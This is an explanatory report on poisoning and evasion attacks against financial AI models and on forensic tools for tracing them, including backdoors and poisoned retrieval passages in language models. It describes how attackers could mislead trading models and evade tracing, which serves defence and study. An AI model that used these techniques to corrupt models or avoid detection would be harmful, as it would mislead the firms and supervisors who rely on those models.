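A change too small for people to notice can make an image classifier mistake a panda for a gibbon, because models learn any pattern that helps them predict, including fragile ones. Models trained on similar data often learn the same fragile patterns, so a change that fools one can fool others. Forecasting models probably learn largely from the same public prices. Hofweber and colleagues therefore conclude that an attacker could mislead investment firms' models without seeing them.

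This is an evasion attack because it changes only the inputs to trained models. A successful attack could also affect later models. The price history would contain a real crash that came after the attacker's pattern, and models retrained on it could learn to expect a crash whenever the pattern appeared. As in clean-label poisoning, the recorded outcome would be accurate.

Hofweber and colleagues give three reasons why investigators would struggle to detect the attack. One is that the forecast comes true, so a firm using outcomes analysis, which compares forecasts with what happened, would find that its model had been right. This is less of an obstacle for market investigators, who can start from the trades that came before the fall.

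Another reason is that several investors could split the trades, each moving different stocks. This would seriously hinder surveillance that looks for one account or a known pattern. Hofweber and colleagues accept that a series of trades that quickly pushed a stock to a particular price might give the attackers away, but they think detection would be so hard that attackers could keep trying until they succeeded. Whether they could depends on how likely each attempt is to be noticed. If each attempt had a 5% chance of success and, independently, a 10% chance of being noticed, someone would notice the attackers before they succeeded about 66% of the time. If the chance of being noticed were only 1%, this would drop to about 16%.

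Their last reason is that hardly anyone knows this could happen. Awareness will grow as regulators study how trading models behave. In April 2026 the Bank of England told members of parliament that it was working with other countries to test whether AI trading agents would "herd", or all trade in the same direction, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). These tests could show how far one misleading signal would spread, even if their designers do not have an attacker in mind.

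### What would have to be true for the crash to happen

Hofweber and colleagues did not run an experiment, and they say it is hard to know how likely the attack is to work. The attack works only if many models react in the same way, the attacker can afford to move the prices, and nothing stops the fall once it begins.

The evidence that different models react alike comes mostly from image classifiers, though Hofweber and colleagues also cite work on models that forecast prices. Trading firms have good reasons to differ, because a firm gains little from making the same forecast as everyone else. They also use private data and forecast over different periods. But the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus*, published in April 2025, warns that widespread use of a few vendors' models or datasets could lead firms to take similar positions. It also cites a point from the Financial Stability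 Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, that AI could help investment managers offer more customised products and so make their positions less alike.

Hofweber and colleagues expect the attacker to lose money but do not estimate how much. Other traders would tend to push a distorted price back, so the attacker would have to keep paying to hold it in place. A state might accept a large loss to damage an enemy's economy. A company would find such a loss harder to justify, especially when nobody can say how large it would be.

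To see how much the last condition matters, suppose the models' first wave of selling lowers the market by *d* percent. Each further fall of 1% leads to enough new selling to lower prices by another *r* percent, after subtracting the effect of people who buy because prices are low. The total fall is then

$$d+rd+r^2d+\dots=\frac{d}{1-r}\qquad(0\le r<1)$$

Suppose also that the first wave would be 4% if the attack fooled every forecasting model and 1% if it fooled only a quarter of them.

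| Models fooled | First fall | Total if *r* = 0.2 | Total if *r* = 0.5 | Total if *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4% | 5% | 8% | 20% |
| A quarter | 1% | 1.25% | 2% | 5% |

These figures are invented, but they show that the same manipulation could cause an ordinary bad day or a historic crash. If *r* reached 1, the selling would sustain itself until something else stopped it.

Circuit breakers, which are rules that halt trading when prices move too far, might catch the manipulation. In the United States, falls of 7% and 13% in the S&P 500 index usually halt trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day. A halt gives people time to look for the cause, but does not oblige anyone to buy. In March 2020 the pandemic triggered four such halts, and on one of those days the index still closed about 12% down.

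In *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (2025), Stephen Cecchetti, Robin Lumsdaine and two co-authors reviewed these safeguards for a scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors threats to the EU's financial system as a whole. They report that circuit breakers can calm trading once they take effect, but prices can become more volatile as they approach the threshold that triggers them. Flash crashes have so far done limited damage, because prices soon recovered and only a few institutions suffered. Cecchetti and colleagues nevertheless warn that AI could spread the effects beyond high-speed traders.

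Hofweber and colleagues admit that the fall might be brief, but argue that prices might stay low if nobody realised an attack had caused it. I find this the weakest step in the argument. Investors who value companies by their profits can buy when they think a share price is too low, even if they don't know why it fell.

The crash of October 1987 gives Hofweber and colleagues some support, however. The S&P 500 fell by about 20% in one day, partly because many funds used computerised strategies that sold as prices fell. No single piece of news explained the crash, and the market took about two years to regain its earlier peak. Bargain hunters can therefore buy too late to prevent a severe fall.

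A smaller version of the attack, aimed at one company's shares, could make the attacker money. Hofweber and colleagues think this version is easier and more likely. It would also give investigators more evidence, because the attacker would have to bet against the shares before they fell, and there would be a record of that bet.

### When a bank has to report an incident

Unlike trade surveillance, incident reporting can cover a corrupted loan file. The table gives the reporting deadlines under three sets of rules: the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025; a US rule for banks that took effect in 2022; and a rule for listed companies that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2023.

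| Rule | What starts the clock | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | The firm becomes aware of an incident and classifies it as major | 4 hours after classification, and no more than 24 hours after becoming aware |
| US bank rule | The bank determines that a reportable incident has occurred | 36 hours |
| SEC rule | The company determines that a cybersecurity incident is material | Four business days |

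Under DORA, an incident is major if it affects critical services and either involves malicious, unauthorised access to the firm's systems that could compromise data, or crosses at least two thresholds from a list. These include lasting more than 24 hours, costing more than €100,000, affecting more than 10% of the clients who use a service, and damaging the integrity of critical data in a way that harms the business.

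The lender whose employee changed 400 labels from "defaulted" to "repaid" would probably have to report the change under DORA if it discovered it. The false labels would have been in the file for far longer than 24 hours, and they would have damaged data the lender based its credit decisions on. The duty to report might apply even though the employee had permission to edit the file.

The US bank rule might not require the bank to report the same discovery. It covers incidents that materially disrupt or degrade a bank's operations, or are reasonably likely to. For example, an incident qualifies if it stops the bank from serving a material portion of its customers or threatens a business line whose failure would cause a material loss. The builders whose records the employee changed made up only 2% of the loan book, and the bank could keep lending to everyone.

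The SEC rule covers "unauthorized" events on a company's information systems. Falsified records might qualify if the consequences were important to investors. But the ring of borrowers that repaid its small loans would have done nothing unauthorised on the lender's systems.

US banks must also report suspected crimes by their own staff, whatever the amount, normally within 30 days of detecting the relevant facts. This may be the most useful rule in the case of the 400 labels, because the bank would only have to suspect the employee of a crime, without deciding whether a model had failed or how badly.

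All these rules depend on somebody first noticing that something is wrong. If the lender's risk committee blamed the extra defaults on a weaker economy and recalibrated the model, it would have no incident to classify and no reporting deadline to meet. The lender could follow every reporting rule in good faith while still using the poisoned model.

The ESRB's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) gives a hypothetical example of such a mistake. In one scenario, foreign intelligence services use AI to enter the systems of large banks and financial authorities. The banks notice anomalies but generally attribute them to "system noise", while the European Central Bank and several national central banks remain convinced that nobody has broken in. The intruders steal information and do not poison any data, but intruders with such access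 might also be able to change a training file. The ESRB evidently considers it plausible that experts could misread the signs.

Reporting is harder still when the corrupted data comes from outside the bank. The US rule requires a bank's service providers to warn it about serious disruptions that last four hours or more. A data feed that arrives on time with wrong values may not look like a disruption to the provider. DORA requires most firms to keep a register of their technology suppliers, but the ESRB notes that these might miss dependencies further down the supply chain, including open-source components. A bank might therefore hear about a corrupted source without knowing its model depends on it.

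A reporting duty can still help once a bank has recognised an attack. In the earlier example, banks had a 50% chance of completing each of three steps: noticing a problem, recognising it as manipulation and telling someone outside. Outsiders therefore learned of 12.5% of attacks. A reporting rule that every bank obeyed would raise this to 25%, and only improvements in the first two steps could raise it further. The public might still learn nothing, because reports to supervisors are usually confidential.

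### What international bodies have warned about

International bodies and central banks have mentioned manipulated training data, but usually in passing. The Bank of England's 2025 report mentions data poisoning in one sentence, as an example of how attackers could target a model while a firm is developing it. The report covers accidental errors in shared data in more detail. If many banks relied on the same data library and it contained an unknown error or bias, they could all misjudge the same risks and misprice credit. When the losses appeared, banks might cut lending to the wider economy.

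Cecchetti and colleagues similarly warn that a corrupt data update could cause many institutions to fail at once if they used the same source. They add that traditional stress tests do not capture this risk well because they follow loans between banks. Deliberately corrupting the source could have the same effect as an accidental corrupt update.

The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) brings together the world's market regulators. In a March 2025 consultation report, IOSCO discusses poisoning in a footnote on cyberattacks, with the example of an attacker who introduces malware into a model's training data or internal numbers. That example is misleading for finance, where a poisoned record can be an ordinary loan or payment with no malicious code. A bank that scanned its training data for malware would not find any of the 400 false labels.

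IOSCO lists data drift separately, among the data problems that regulators and self-regulatory organisations mentioned most often in its survey. If a bank makes the same division, its security team might look for intruders while its modelling team deals with drift, and both might miss the possibility that someone caused the drift on purpose. About half of those surveyed did not answer several questions about AI risks, which IOSCO says could reflect gaps in their knowledge.

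On 25 May 2026 IOSCO published tools to help regulators supervise AI in capital markets. The tools cover the whole life of an AI system and apply to traditional machine learning as well as generative and agentic AI, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report supervisory toolkit for AI use in capital markets* (2026). They cover a wider range than the US bank guidance of April 2026, but they are not binding.

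The FSB's October 2025 report on AI dealt mainly with how authorities can track financial firms' use of the technology, including their dependence on outside suppliers. Knowing which firms share a supplier would help regulators find the other victims of a corrupted feed, but it would not help them detect the corruption in the first place.

By the summer of 2026, the warnings had become more urgent and focused on hacking. The *Warning of the European Systemic Risk Board* (25 June 2026) says that advanced AI models can find software flaws and carry out full-scale attacks much faster than before. In July, according to AJ Bell's *Rapid AI advances raising financial stability risks*, the Bank of England said that AI had significantly increased the risks to financial stability from cyber and operational weaknesses.

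These warnings are about break-ins, but they are also relevant to poisoning, because AI could give many more people the access needed to flip labels. AI would help a ring of borrowers much less, because they already have the access they need.

### Could someone poison the supervisors' own tools?

Supervisors increasingly use AI themselves. IOSCO surveyed six self-regulatory organisations, which are industry bodies that supervise their own members. Four already used AI for regulatory tasks such as sorting documents, spotting anomalies and predicting which firms were high-risk. They saw market surveillance as an important future use, partly because AI might reduce false alerts. None said it was using AI to examine the AI systems of the firms it supervised. IOSCO did not ask its member regulators about their own use of AI, but in June 2026 it reported that authorities were increasingly adopting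 such tools (Bulusu, 2026, *IOSCO report highlights increased adoption of AI by regulators*).

In principle, someone could poison these tools in the same ways as a bank's models. A supervisor's tool may learn from reports that regulated firms write about themselves, and a firm that wants to avoid an inspection has a reason to influence it. A surveillance model may also learn from analysts' decisions on past alerts. Suppose 20 of the 200 alerts for a certain trading pattern turned out to be manipulation. A group of traders then triggers 200 more alerts with similar but legitimate trades, and analysts correctly close them all. The recorded rate of manipulation for that pattern falls from 10% to 5%, and a model trained on those decisions may rank such alerts lower. This would be clean-label poisoning, because every decision in the training data was correct.

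The traders would be taking a considerable risk, since 200 alerts could attract the attention they wanted to avoid. A supervisor also has some advantages over a bank. It can compare reports from many firms, check them against its own inspections and keep its older, rule-based alerts running alongside the new model. If the model started ignoring cases the rules still flagged, staff would have a reason to investigate.

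Some of this protection disappears if supervisors and banks depend on the same suppliers. A corrupted dataset could then cause errors in both the bank's model and the tool meant to check it. Cecchetti and colleagues warn supervisors against trusting AI too much in their own work and say they should ideally build their own AI systems. That would reduce the shared risk, but authorities have tight budgets and compete with banks and technology companies for the people who could do it. Marlene Amstad, who chairs IOSCO's forum on supervisory technology, named data, cybersecurity, skills and funding as remaining challenges in comments published by Disruption Banking.

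## Can investigators trace a bad decision back to the data that caused it?

Researchers have built tools that trace bad decisions back to the data that caused them, and the tools work well in the laboratory. Starting from a single wrong output, the most accurate ones find more than 95% of the poisoned records and flag few clean ones. They are designed to identify which data carried the manipulation, mostly on the assumption that manipulation took place. Their developers have tested them on images, malware, text and computer code, but not on loans, payments or trades.

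### From one wrong output to the records behind it

Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, set out the problem and proposed a way to solve it. An investigator needs the finished model, its training data, details of how the developers trained it, and one input that the model got wrong. The method then works by elimination:

1. Sort the training records into clusters according to how they affect the model's internal numbers.
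2. Make the model approximately "unlearn" one cluster, which is quicker than retraining it without those records.
3. Check the wrong output again. If it hasn't changed, the error did not depend on that cluster, so set the cluster aside as innocent.
4. Sort the remaining records into new clusters and repeat until there is nothing more to set aside.

The remaining records are the suspected poison. Shan and colleagues work with groups because a single poisoned record usually has little effect. Testing every possible group would take far too long, since even 300 records can form more groups than there are atoms in the observable universe. Eliminating clusters avoids that search and requires only a yes or no for each cluster, which is easier to get than an exact measure of each record's contribution.

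Shan and colleagues tested the method on image and malware classifiers, using three attacks that changed labels and three clean-label attacks. More than 98.4% of the records it flagged were poisoned (precision), and it found more than 96.8% of all poisoned records (recall). At those rates, a lender whose employee had changed 400 loan labels would get a list of about 393 loans, 387 with false labels and six with accurate ones. The researchers consider high precision essential because the results could lead to false accusations.

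The method is designed for attackers who poison at most half of the data and do not interfere with training itself. This excludes a contractor who plants a backdoor by tampering with a model's random numbers. The method also traces only the attack that caused the particular error under investigation, so if two groups had poisoned the same model independently, the investigator would need a wrong output from each attack.

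An evasion attack or ordinary inaccuracy can also cause a wrong output. Shan and colleagues discuss using their tool to check for these other causes, but leave a full study to others.

### Scoring each record

Investigators can also try to estimate how strongly each record pushed the model towards the wrong output. The influence function, an older technique, does this for simple linear models. When Shan and colleagues used it to trace a basic backdoor in a small image classifier, precision and recall were both below 69%. On a larger image collection, the calculation had not finished after 15 days on four graphics processors.

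Newer scores use gradients. The gradient for a record shows how a small change in each of the model's internal numbers would affect the error on that record, and training uses it to decide which way to adjust them. Rose, Lycklama and colleagues (2024), in *UTrace*, build on a score of this kind:

$$I(z,\hat z)=\sum_{t}\eta_t\,\cos\big(g_t(z),\,g_t(\hat z)\big)$$

Here *z* is a training record and *ẑ* is the input the model got wrong, paired with the wrong answer. The sum runs over checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. At checkpoint *t*, $g_t$ is the gradient and $\eta_t$ is the size of the training step. The cosine is 1 when the gradients for *z* and *ẑ* point the same way, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposed. A high total means learning from *z* also helped teach the model the wrong answer.

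Such scores have an advantage when an attacker spreads out the poisoned data. The ring of borrowers, for example, repaid 80 small loans to make an unusual combination of traits look safe. Before the attack, 12 of 40 borrowers with that combination had defaulted. Suppose the ring took out 40 loans through each of two brokers, and the lender approves anyone with a predicted default rate below 20%.

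| Loans removed | Recorded default rate | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 of 120 (10%) | Approve |
| One broker's 40 loans | 12 of 80 (15%) | Approve |
| Both brokers' 80 loans | 12 of 40 (30%) | Reject |

An investigator who removed one broker's loans at a time would clear both brokers, because the model would still give the approval after each removal. Rose, Lycklama and colleagues identify this weakness in methods based on unlearning. A gradient score for one loan at a given checkpoint doesn't depend on how many similar loans are in the file, so all 80 would get high scores.

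But the loans of the 28 honest borrowers who had the same traits and also repaid would score high too, because they pushed the model in the same direction. If the investigator flagged every high-scoring loan, about a quarter of the flagged loans would be legitimate.

### Tracing the supplier

When several firms train a model together, it may be more useful to know which firm supplied the poisoned data than which records were poisoned. Rose, Lycklama and colleagues designed UTrace for joint training under encryption, where no participant sees another's data. Releasing a score for every record could reveal private information, so UTrace gives each data owner a single score, the average of its highest record scores. Averaging all of an owner's scores would hide a small number of poisoned records. Averaging the top 32 worked well in their image tests.

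Most of the UTrace experiments had ten data owners, one to four of them malicious. The experiments used ten attacks and four datasets: two of images, one of malware and one of film reviews. The researchers set the accusation threshold so that ordinary errors would lead to a false accusation about 0.1% of the time. The table shows the share of malicious owners that UTrace identified in one set of image tests.

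| Attack | One malicious owner | Four malicious owners |
|---|---|---|
| Simple backdoor | 99.8% | 95.5% |
| Attack on one group of cases | 72.2% | 24.0% |
| Clean-label attack on chosen inputs | 50.0% | 0% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 35.3% | 0.2% |

UTrace wrongly flagged at most 0.1% of the honest owners in these tests. It worked very well against the simple backdoor but was much weaker against the attacks that most resemble poisoning by bank customers. The attack on one group is the type that Jagielski and colleagues developed, and it most closely resembles corrupting one segment of a loan book. When four owners acted together, UTrace usually failed to identify them, but a rival method that unlearned one owner's data at a time identified even fewer, only 1.6%.

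The scores can still help when they are too low to justify an accusation. In the clean-label attack on chosen inputs, the owner with the highest score was malicious every time, even in the tests where UTrace accused nobody. An investigator with time to audit only one firm could have used the scores to choose which one.

Owners may have deleted their data by the time of an investigation, so UTrace saves compressed gradients during training. For one image dataset, this preparation took 374 hours under encryption if the computers could be trusted to follow the rules, and 1,372 hours if some might break them. Each later trace took less than four minutes over a fast local network, or up to about six hours over a slower, long-distance connection.

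*Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2024) presents FLForensics, a method for federated learning, where participants share model updates but not data. The central server saves the model and everyone's updates at intervals. After the model makes an error, the server calculates how far each participant's updates moved the model towards the wrong answer.

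An honest participant can look guilty on this measure. A bank whose customers almost always repay will push the shared model towards predicting "repaid" for everyone, including a fraudster. FLForensics therefore calculates a second score using a random input paired with the same answer. The honest bank would score high on both inputs, but an attacker would score high only on the one the attack targeted.

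Jia and colleagues ran three attacks on each of five datasets, usually with 100 participants, 20 of them malicious. In 12 of the 15 tests, FLForensics flagged no honest participants as malicious, and in the other three it flagged one to three. It missed malicious participants in only two tests, and at most two participants each time. When it used only the first score, it often flagged about ten of the 80 honest participants.

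FLForensics did badly when the attack failed. In one test, the attackers used a trigger so small that it almost never worked. FLForensics missed all 20 attackers and flagged ten honest participants. A bank that used such a tool on an ordinary error could therefore blame innocent partners. To guard against this, Jia and colleagues propose checking whether an error's two scores are similar for every suspicious group of participants. If they are, the error probably did not come from an attack.

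Jia and colleagues also tested attackers who tried to avoid being traced. When the malicious participants sent poisoned updates only every tenth round, FLForensics again accused ten honest participants, but the attack worked less than 12% of the time. They conclude that the changes that make attackers harder to trace also weaken the attack.

The paper mentions credit-risk prediction as a use of federated learning, but its experiments use images and tweets. FLForensics finds attackers by looking for clusters among the participants' scores. Swift's trial of federated learning had 13 banks, and if two or three of them were attackers, it would be much harder to tell a real cluster from a coincidence.

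### Documents that a language model reads

Many firms connect a language model to a collection of documents. When someone asks a question, the system retrieves the most relevant passages and the model writes an answer from them. An attacker can plant a false passage in the collection. Researchers call this poisoning too, although it leaves the model unchanged and so is closer to an evasion attack as defined here. The investigator has to check only the passages the model read for that answer, perhaps 50, rather than millions of training records.

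TracLLM is a tool for tracing a bad answer to the passages that caused it. It measures how likely the model is to produce that answer when it sees only some of the passages, and gradually narrows the search. This requires running the model many times. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) found in *AttnTrace* that TracLLM took more than 100 seconds per answer, while their own method took about ten.

AttnTrace uses attention weights, the numbers that determine how much each word in the input affects the words the model writes. For each passage, it averages only the highest weights, because the others are mostly noise. Attackers may plant several similar passages, which then share the attention. If the model represents *m* words identically, each can receive at most 1/*m* of its attention, so ten copies of the same false statement would get at most 10% each. AttnTrace therefore repeats the calculation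 on random selections of passages, which usually contain fewer copies, so each copy gets more attention.

On the HotpotQA question set, AttnTrace had a precision and recall of 95%, compared with 80% for TracLLM. Precision and recall were equal because the attackers wrote five false passages for each question and each tool flagged five passages. A real investigator would not know how many to look for. If the attacker had planted only one, a tool that flagged five would have been wrong about at least four.

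*Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, May 2026) goes further and looks for the exact words that caused a bad answer. The method needs only a log of the passages the language model read and the ability to run the model again, not access to its internals. It hides one passage at a time to see which one the bad answer depends on, does the same with sentences and phrases, and then repeatedly halves the text. For example, if a model said that the capital of Australia was Sydney, the method would look for the shortest piece of text whose removal stopped the model from saying so.

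Cui and Liu tested six language models against five attacks, using two sets of questions. On the easier set, the overlap between the words their method marked and the words the attacker had planted averaged 84% to 97%, depending on the attack. On the harder set it was 67% to 94%.

These figures cover only answers that repeated a planted falsehood. For five of the six models, 3% to 17% of answers on the easier set and 25% to 48% on the harder set matched nothing the attackers had planted. The sixth model, GPT-5 mini, declined to answer most of the time. The unmatched answers must include the correct ones, since all other answers were refusals or repeated falsehoods, so these percentages overstate how often tracing failed. But when an unmatched answer was wrong, the investigator had no planted claim to connect it to.

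Bad decisions in finance could often be hard to trace because a model's output may not appear in any of the documents it read. If an assistant gives the wrong figure for a company's debt, an investigator can search the source passages for that figure. But a trading firm may use a model to read 40 news articles and rate the company's prospects from 1 to 10. A rating of 3 would not appear in any of the articles. The investigator could hide one article at a time and see how the rating changed, but genuine bad news would also lower the rating, so this test might not distinguish it from a manipulated article.

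### When only the training files remain

Developers of large models rarely keep gradients from training, and many models answer without retrieving any documents. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, July 2026) deals with this situation for models that complete programmers' code. An attacker plants files in the training data so that the model suggests insecure code when a trigger appears.

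The CodeTracer tool starts from one insecure code suggestion. A separate language model describes what the code does and why it is unsafe, ignoring details such as variable names. The tool then finds the 500 training files that most resemble the suggestion, and the language model judges whether each does the same unsafe thing. Tracing a suggestion took less than a minute and cost about $0.33.

Most tests had 20 poisoned files among 80,000 clean ones. CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files, while the method of Shan and colleagues missed 17% to 89% in the same tests. Gao and colleagues explain that poisoned code is designed to look like ordinary code, so it does not form a separate cluster. The high precision and recall that Shan and colleagues' method achieved on images and malware did not carry over to code, and may not carry over to loans.

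CodeTracer also wrongly flagged between 25 and 72 clean files. That is less than 0.1% of the clean files, but when only 20 files were poisoned, more than half of the flagged files were clean. These errors hardly matter for repairing the model. The attacks succeeded between 17% and 89% of the time before the investigation, and at most 3% of the time after the researchers deleted the flagged files. The errors would matter much more if each file came from a different borrower or broker and the bank treated a flagged file as evidence against whoever supplied it.

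Gao and colleagues assume that the people who report bad outputs are honest. But someone could invent a report to get another person's data removed or to have that person blamed for an attack. A data vendor might do this to a competitor. Gao and colleagues suggest having a person review reports before an investigation starts.

CodeTracer works because several lines of insecure code contain many clues about which training files led the model to write them. A credit model, by contrast, outputs a single number, and thousands of legitimate loans could have contributed to it.

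### What goes wrong in lending and trading

All these methods start from an output that someone knows is wrong. In lending, a default doesn't show that the decision to lend was wrong. In the earlier example of the self-employed builders, the error was the 5% forecast, and back-testing that group would expose it only about a year later. The investigator would then have to trace the low score rather than any particular default. Wrongful rejections might never come to light.

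Trading firms learn the outcome much sooner, but a single bad trade is weak evidence of tampering. A model that is right on 55% of its trades gets the other 45% wrong even when nobody has tampered with it. An investigator would need to find a pattern, such as the model repeatedly overpaying for the same stock.

The investigator also needs usable data or checkpoints that still exist. A bank that buys a finished model from a vendor may have neither. A trading firm that retrains every night may have overwritten the version that made the bad trade, unless it has a policy of keeping old versions. Gradient scores like UTrace's also don't apply directly to random forests, which are common in fraud detection, because their trees aren't trained using gradients.

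On the other hand, many credit models are small enough to retrain on 100,000 loans in minutes. A lender could remove a group of records, retrain the model and see exactly what changed, without relying on approximate unlearning. It could also remove the records of pairs or larger combinations of brokers, which would expose the ring in the example above.

But even exact removal can give the wrong answer, depending on how the attacker poisoned the data. The employee in the earlier example changed 400 of the builders' 500 defaults to "repaid", which left 100 recorded defaults among 2,000 loans, or 5%. If an investigator correctly suspected those 400 loans and removed them, 100 defaults would remain among 1,600 loans, or 6.25%. The model's forecast would barely change, and the investigator might conclude that the 400 loans had not contributed to the error. The investigator would have to correct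 the labels to restore the real rate of 25%.

Removal fails here because the employee erased evidence of defaults instead of adding false records. Gradient scores would not help much either. The file lists 1,900 of the builders' loans as repaid, and if the 400 false ones otherwise look like the rest, all 1,900 will get similar scores. If investigators flagged the whole group, only 21% of the flagged loans would be false. The lender would do better to compare the labels with its payment records, which would show that the money for those 400 loans never arrived.

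With the ring of borrowers, by contrast, every label agrees with the payment records. But removing the ring's 80 loans raises the recorded default rate from 10% to 30%, so an investigator who tested them together would see that they caused the approvals. The test can't, however, distinguish a ring from honest borrowers who have a new local employer. To do that, the lender would have to look for links between the borrowers, such as a shared address, phone or bank account.

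## What does it take to name and prove who did it?

Tracing a bad decision back to its data can, at best, identify a batch of records and who supplied them. Suppose a lender finds that a file of 2,000 loans marks 400 of the 500 loans that defaulted as repaid. The file came from a loan servicer, a firm that collects payments on the lender's behalf. The servicer is the obvious suspect, but the false labels would look the same if someone else had added them.

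### Five explanations for one bad file

| Explanation | Evidence that would favour it | Why that evidence could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The servicer did it | Its managers approved the changes, or received money from people who later borrowed | A dishonest employee may have acted without the managers' knowledge |
| An employee of the lender did it | The servicer's copy of the file is correct, and the lender's access log shows an edit after the file arrived | Someone else may have used the employee's login |
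| An intruder broke into the servicer | The servicer finds malware or unfamiliar logins, and its other clients received altered files too | The break-in may have nothing to do with the labels |
| Someone framed the servicer | The clues are unusually easy to find, and a rival won the contract or a trader had bet against the servicer's shares | Real culprits are often careless, and rivals often gain by luck |
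| It was a mistake | The false labels start on the day of a software update and affect every loan with a certain status code | An attacker could have timed the changes to match the update |

A good first step is to compare the two firms' copies of the file. If only the lender's copy is wrong, the labels changed in transit or after the file arrived. If both copies are wrong, the problem probably began at the servicer, but several of the explanations are still possible.

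The pattern of errors can rule out some kinds of mistake. If clerks had mistyped labels at random, about three quarters of the errors would have changed "repaid" to "defaulted", because three quarters of the loans were repaid. Here all 400 errors changed "defaulted" to "repaid". A software fault could still explain them, for example if the servicer's system recorded any loan it had sold to a debt collector as closed and repaid.

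Finding the people who profited doesn't prove who did it, because many of them may not have been involved. Suppose the false labels lead the lender to approve 1,000 more loans, 30 of them to members of a fraud ring. If 250 of the borrowers default, including all 30 members of the ring, then 88% of the defaulters had nothing to do with the fraud. Payments between the borrowers and someone who could edit the file would be much better evidence.

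Repeated attacks also help narrow the list of suspects. If several of the servicer's clients find similar false labels, the culprit is unlikely to be an employee of one lender. If one lender keeps receiving bad records from unrelated suppliers, investigators should look for someone inside that lender or an outsider with a particular interest in it.

### How investigators attribute hacking

Investigators of computer break-ins have long dealt with similar uncertainty. *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) describes attribution as reducing uncertainty on three levels, and rejects the common view that a case is either solved or unsolvable. Technical analysts work out how the intruder got in. Operational analysts combine this with other information, such as the skills the attack required and the political background, to develop competing explanations. At the strategic level, senior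 officials judge who was responsible and why. Uncertainty usually grows from one level to the next, because logs can record what an intruder did but seldom the motive.

In the servicer's case, investigators might be 95% sure that a particular account changed the labels. If so, they might be 80% sure that the account's owner made the changes, and if that is also true, 60% sure that the owner meant to affect the lender's model. The probability that all three are true is only

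$$0.95\times0.80\times0.60\approx46\%$$

Even with excellent technical evidence, the investigators could therefore be more likely wrong than right if they accused the owner of poisoning. Rid and Buchanan recommend presenting such conclusions as estimates and stating their limits openly.

Combining different kinds of evidence can make it easier to identify who was responsible. In 1998 US officials discovered that spies had broken into computers at the Defense Department, NASA and several universities. Investigators combined computer records with intercepted communications, human sources and old aerial images of suspect buildings, which they checked for new communications equipment. They eventually attributed the break-ins to the Russian government with reasonable certainty. A bank has far fewer sources. It can study its own logs and accounts, but usually needs the police or a court to obtain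 a suspect's messages or another bank's records.

Poisoning may also leave fewer traces than a break-in. Almost every intruder has to get unauthorised code running on someone else's computer, and Rid and Buchanan list the clues this can leave: the email that delivered the code, the servers that controlled it, software from earlier attacks, and the times of day the intruders worked. The ring of borrowers from the earlier examples would leave only loan applications and payments. Hershkovitz similarly notes that poisoning can spread through an institution's ordinary work, and calls forensic attribution "immature and costly".

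Delay makes the search harder. If the servicer deletes access logs after six months and the lender discovers the false labels after a year, nobody can check who was logged in. Rid and Buchanan also note that organisations decide how much to spend on an investigation partly based on the damage. A poisoned model may do little visible damage at first, so the lender may not investigate while the evidence still exists.

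Banks do have some advantages. They check their customers' identities, and a thief has to receive the stolen money somewhere. Rid and Buchanan observe that a financial motive is easier to identify than a political one. They also advise investigators to take insiders more seriously when an attack required hard-to-obtain knowledge. If someone had changed just enough labels to push one group of borrowers over the lender's cut-off, a person who knew the model would be a natural suspect.

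### What the law has to show

US and EU law have no general offence of "poisoning a model", so prosecutors have to charge the conduct under older offences. The facts they have to prove depend on the offence they charge.

In a traditional US commodity manipulation case, regulators typically have to show both that the trader intended to manipulate the price and that the price became artificial, according to a legal commentary on JD Supra (2015). Since July 2011 they have also been able to bring cases for spoofing and for using a manipulative device. A spoofing case doesn't require proof that the price moved. The main US rule against securities fraud requires deception or manipulation in connection with buying or selling a security, and carelessness alone is not enough.

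The EU test focuses on effects. Under Article 12 of *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), usually called the Market Abuse Regulation, an order or trade can be manipulation if it "gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals" about supply, demand or price. The regulator doesn't have to prove intent under this part of the article. The trader can avoid liability by showing a legitimate reason and compliance with an accepted market practice. For false information in the media, or false inputs to a benchmark such as an interest rate, the regulator has to show that the person knew or should have known that the information or input was false or misleading.

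Article 12 does not require the signal to mislead a human, so it could plausibly cover false news written for trading models to read. But it covers only financial instruments, benchmarks and a few related products, so corrupting a lender's records of personal loans would normally fall outside it.

Computer-crime law usually depends on whether a person had permission. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who enter a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they have. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer had not exceeded his access by searching a database for an improper reason, because he was entitled to use it. An employee with permission to open a loan file could make the same argument.

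Another part of the Act covers intentional damage "without authorization", which includes harm to the integrity of data. In 2017 an appeals court upheld the conviction of an IT worker who used his legitimate access to sabotage his employer's systems. This part therefore fits the false labels better. US law also makes it a crime to put false entries in a bank's books to deceive its officers, which may be the simplest charge against a bank employee.

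### When the data comes from customers

The table applies these tests to four ways of corrupting data.

| Conduct | Computer crime | Market manipulation | Fraud or false records |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bank employee changes loan labels | Possibly, depending on the employee's permission | Usually not | Yes, if the employee meant to deceive the bank |
| A ring repays small loans to look safe | Very unlikely | No | Only with proof of a plan to cheat the lender |
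| A trader places fake orders to mislead a rival's model | Very unlikely | Yes | Possibly |
| Someone posts false company news for trading models to read | Very unlikely | Yes in the EU, if it is likely to mislead about the price and the person should have known it was false | Possibly |

The ring is the hardest case because the lender invited the applications and every record is accurate. Prosecutors might argue that the ring damaged the model, but a borrower who repays a loan has done what the lender asked.

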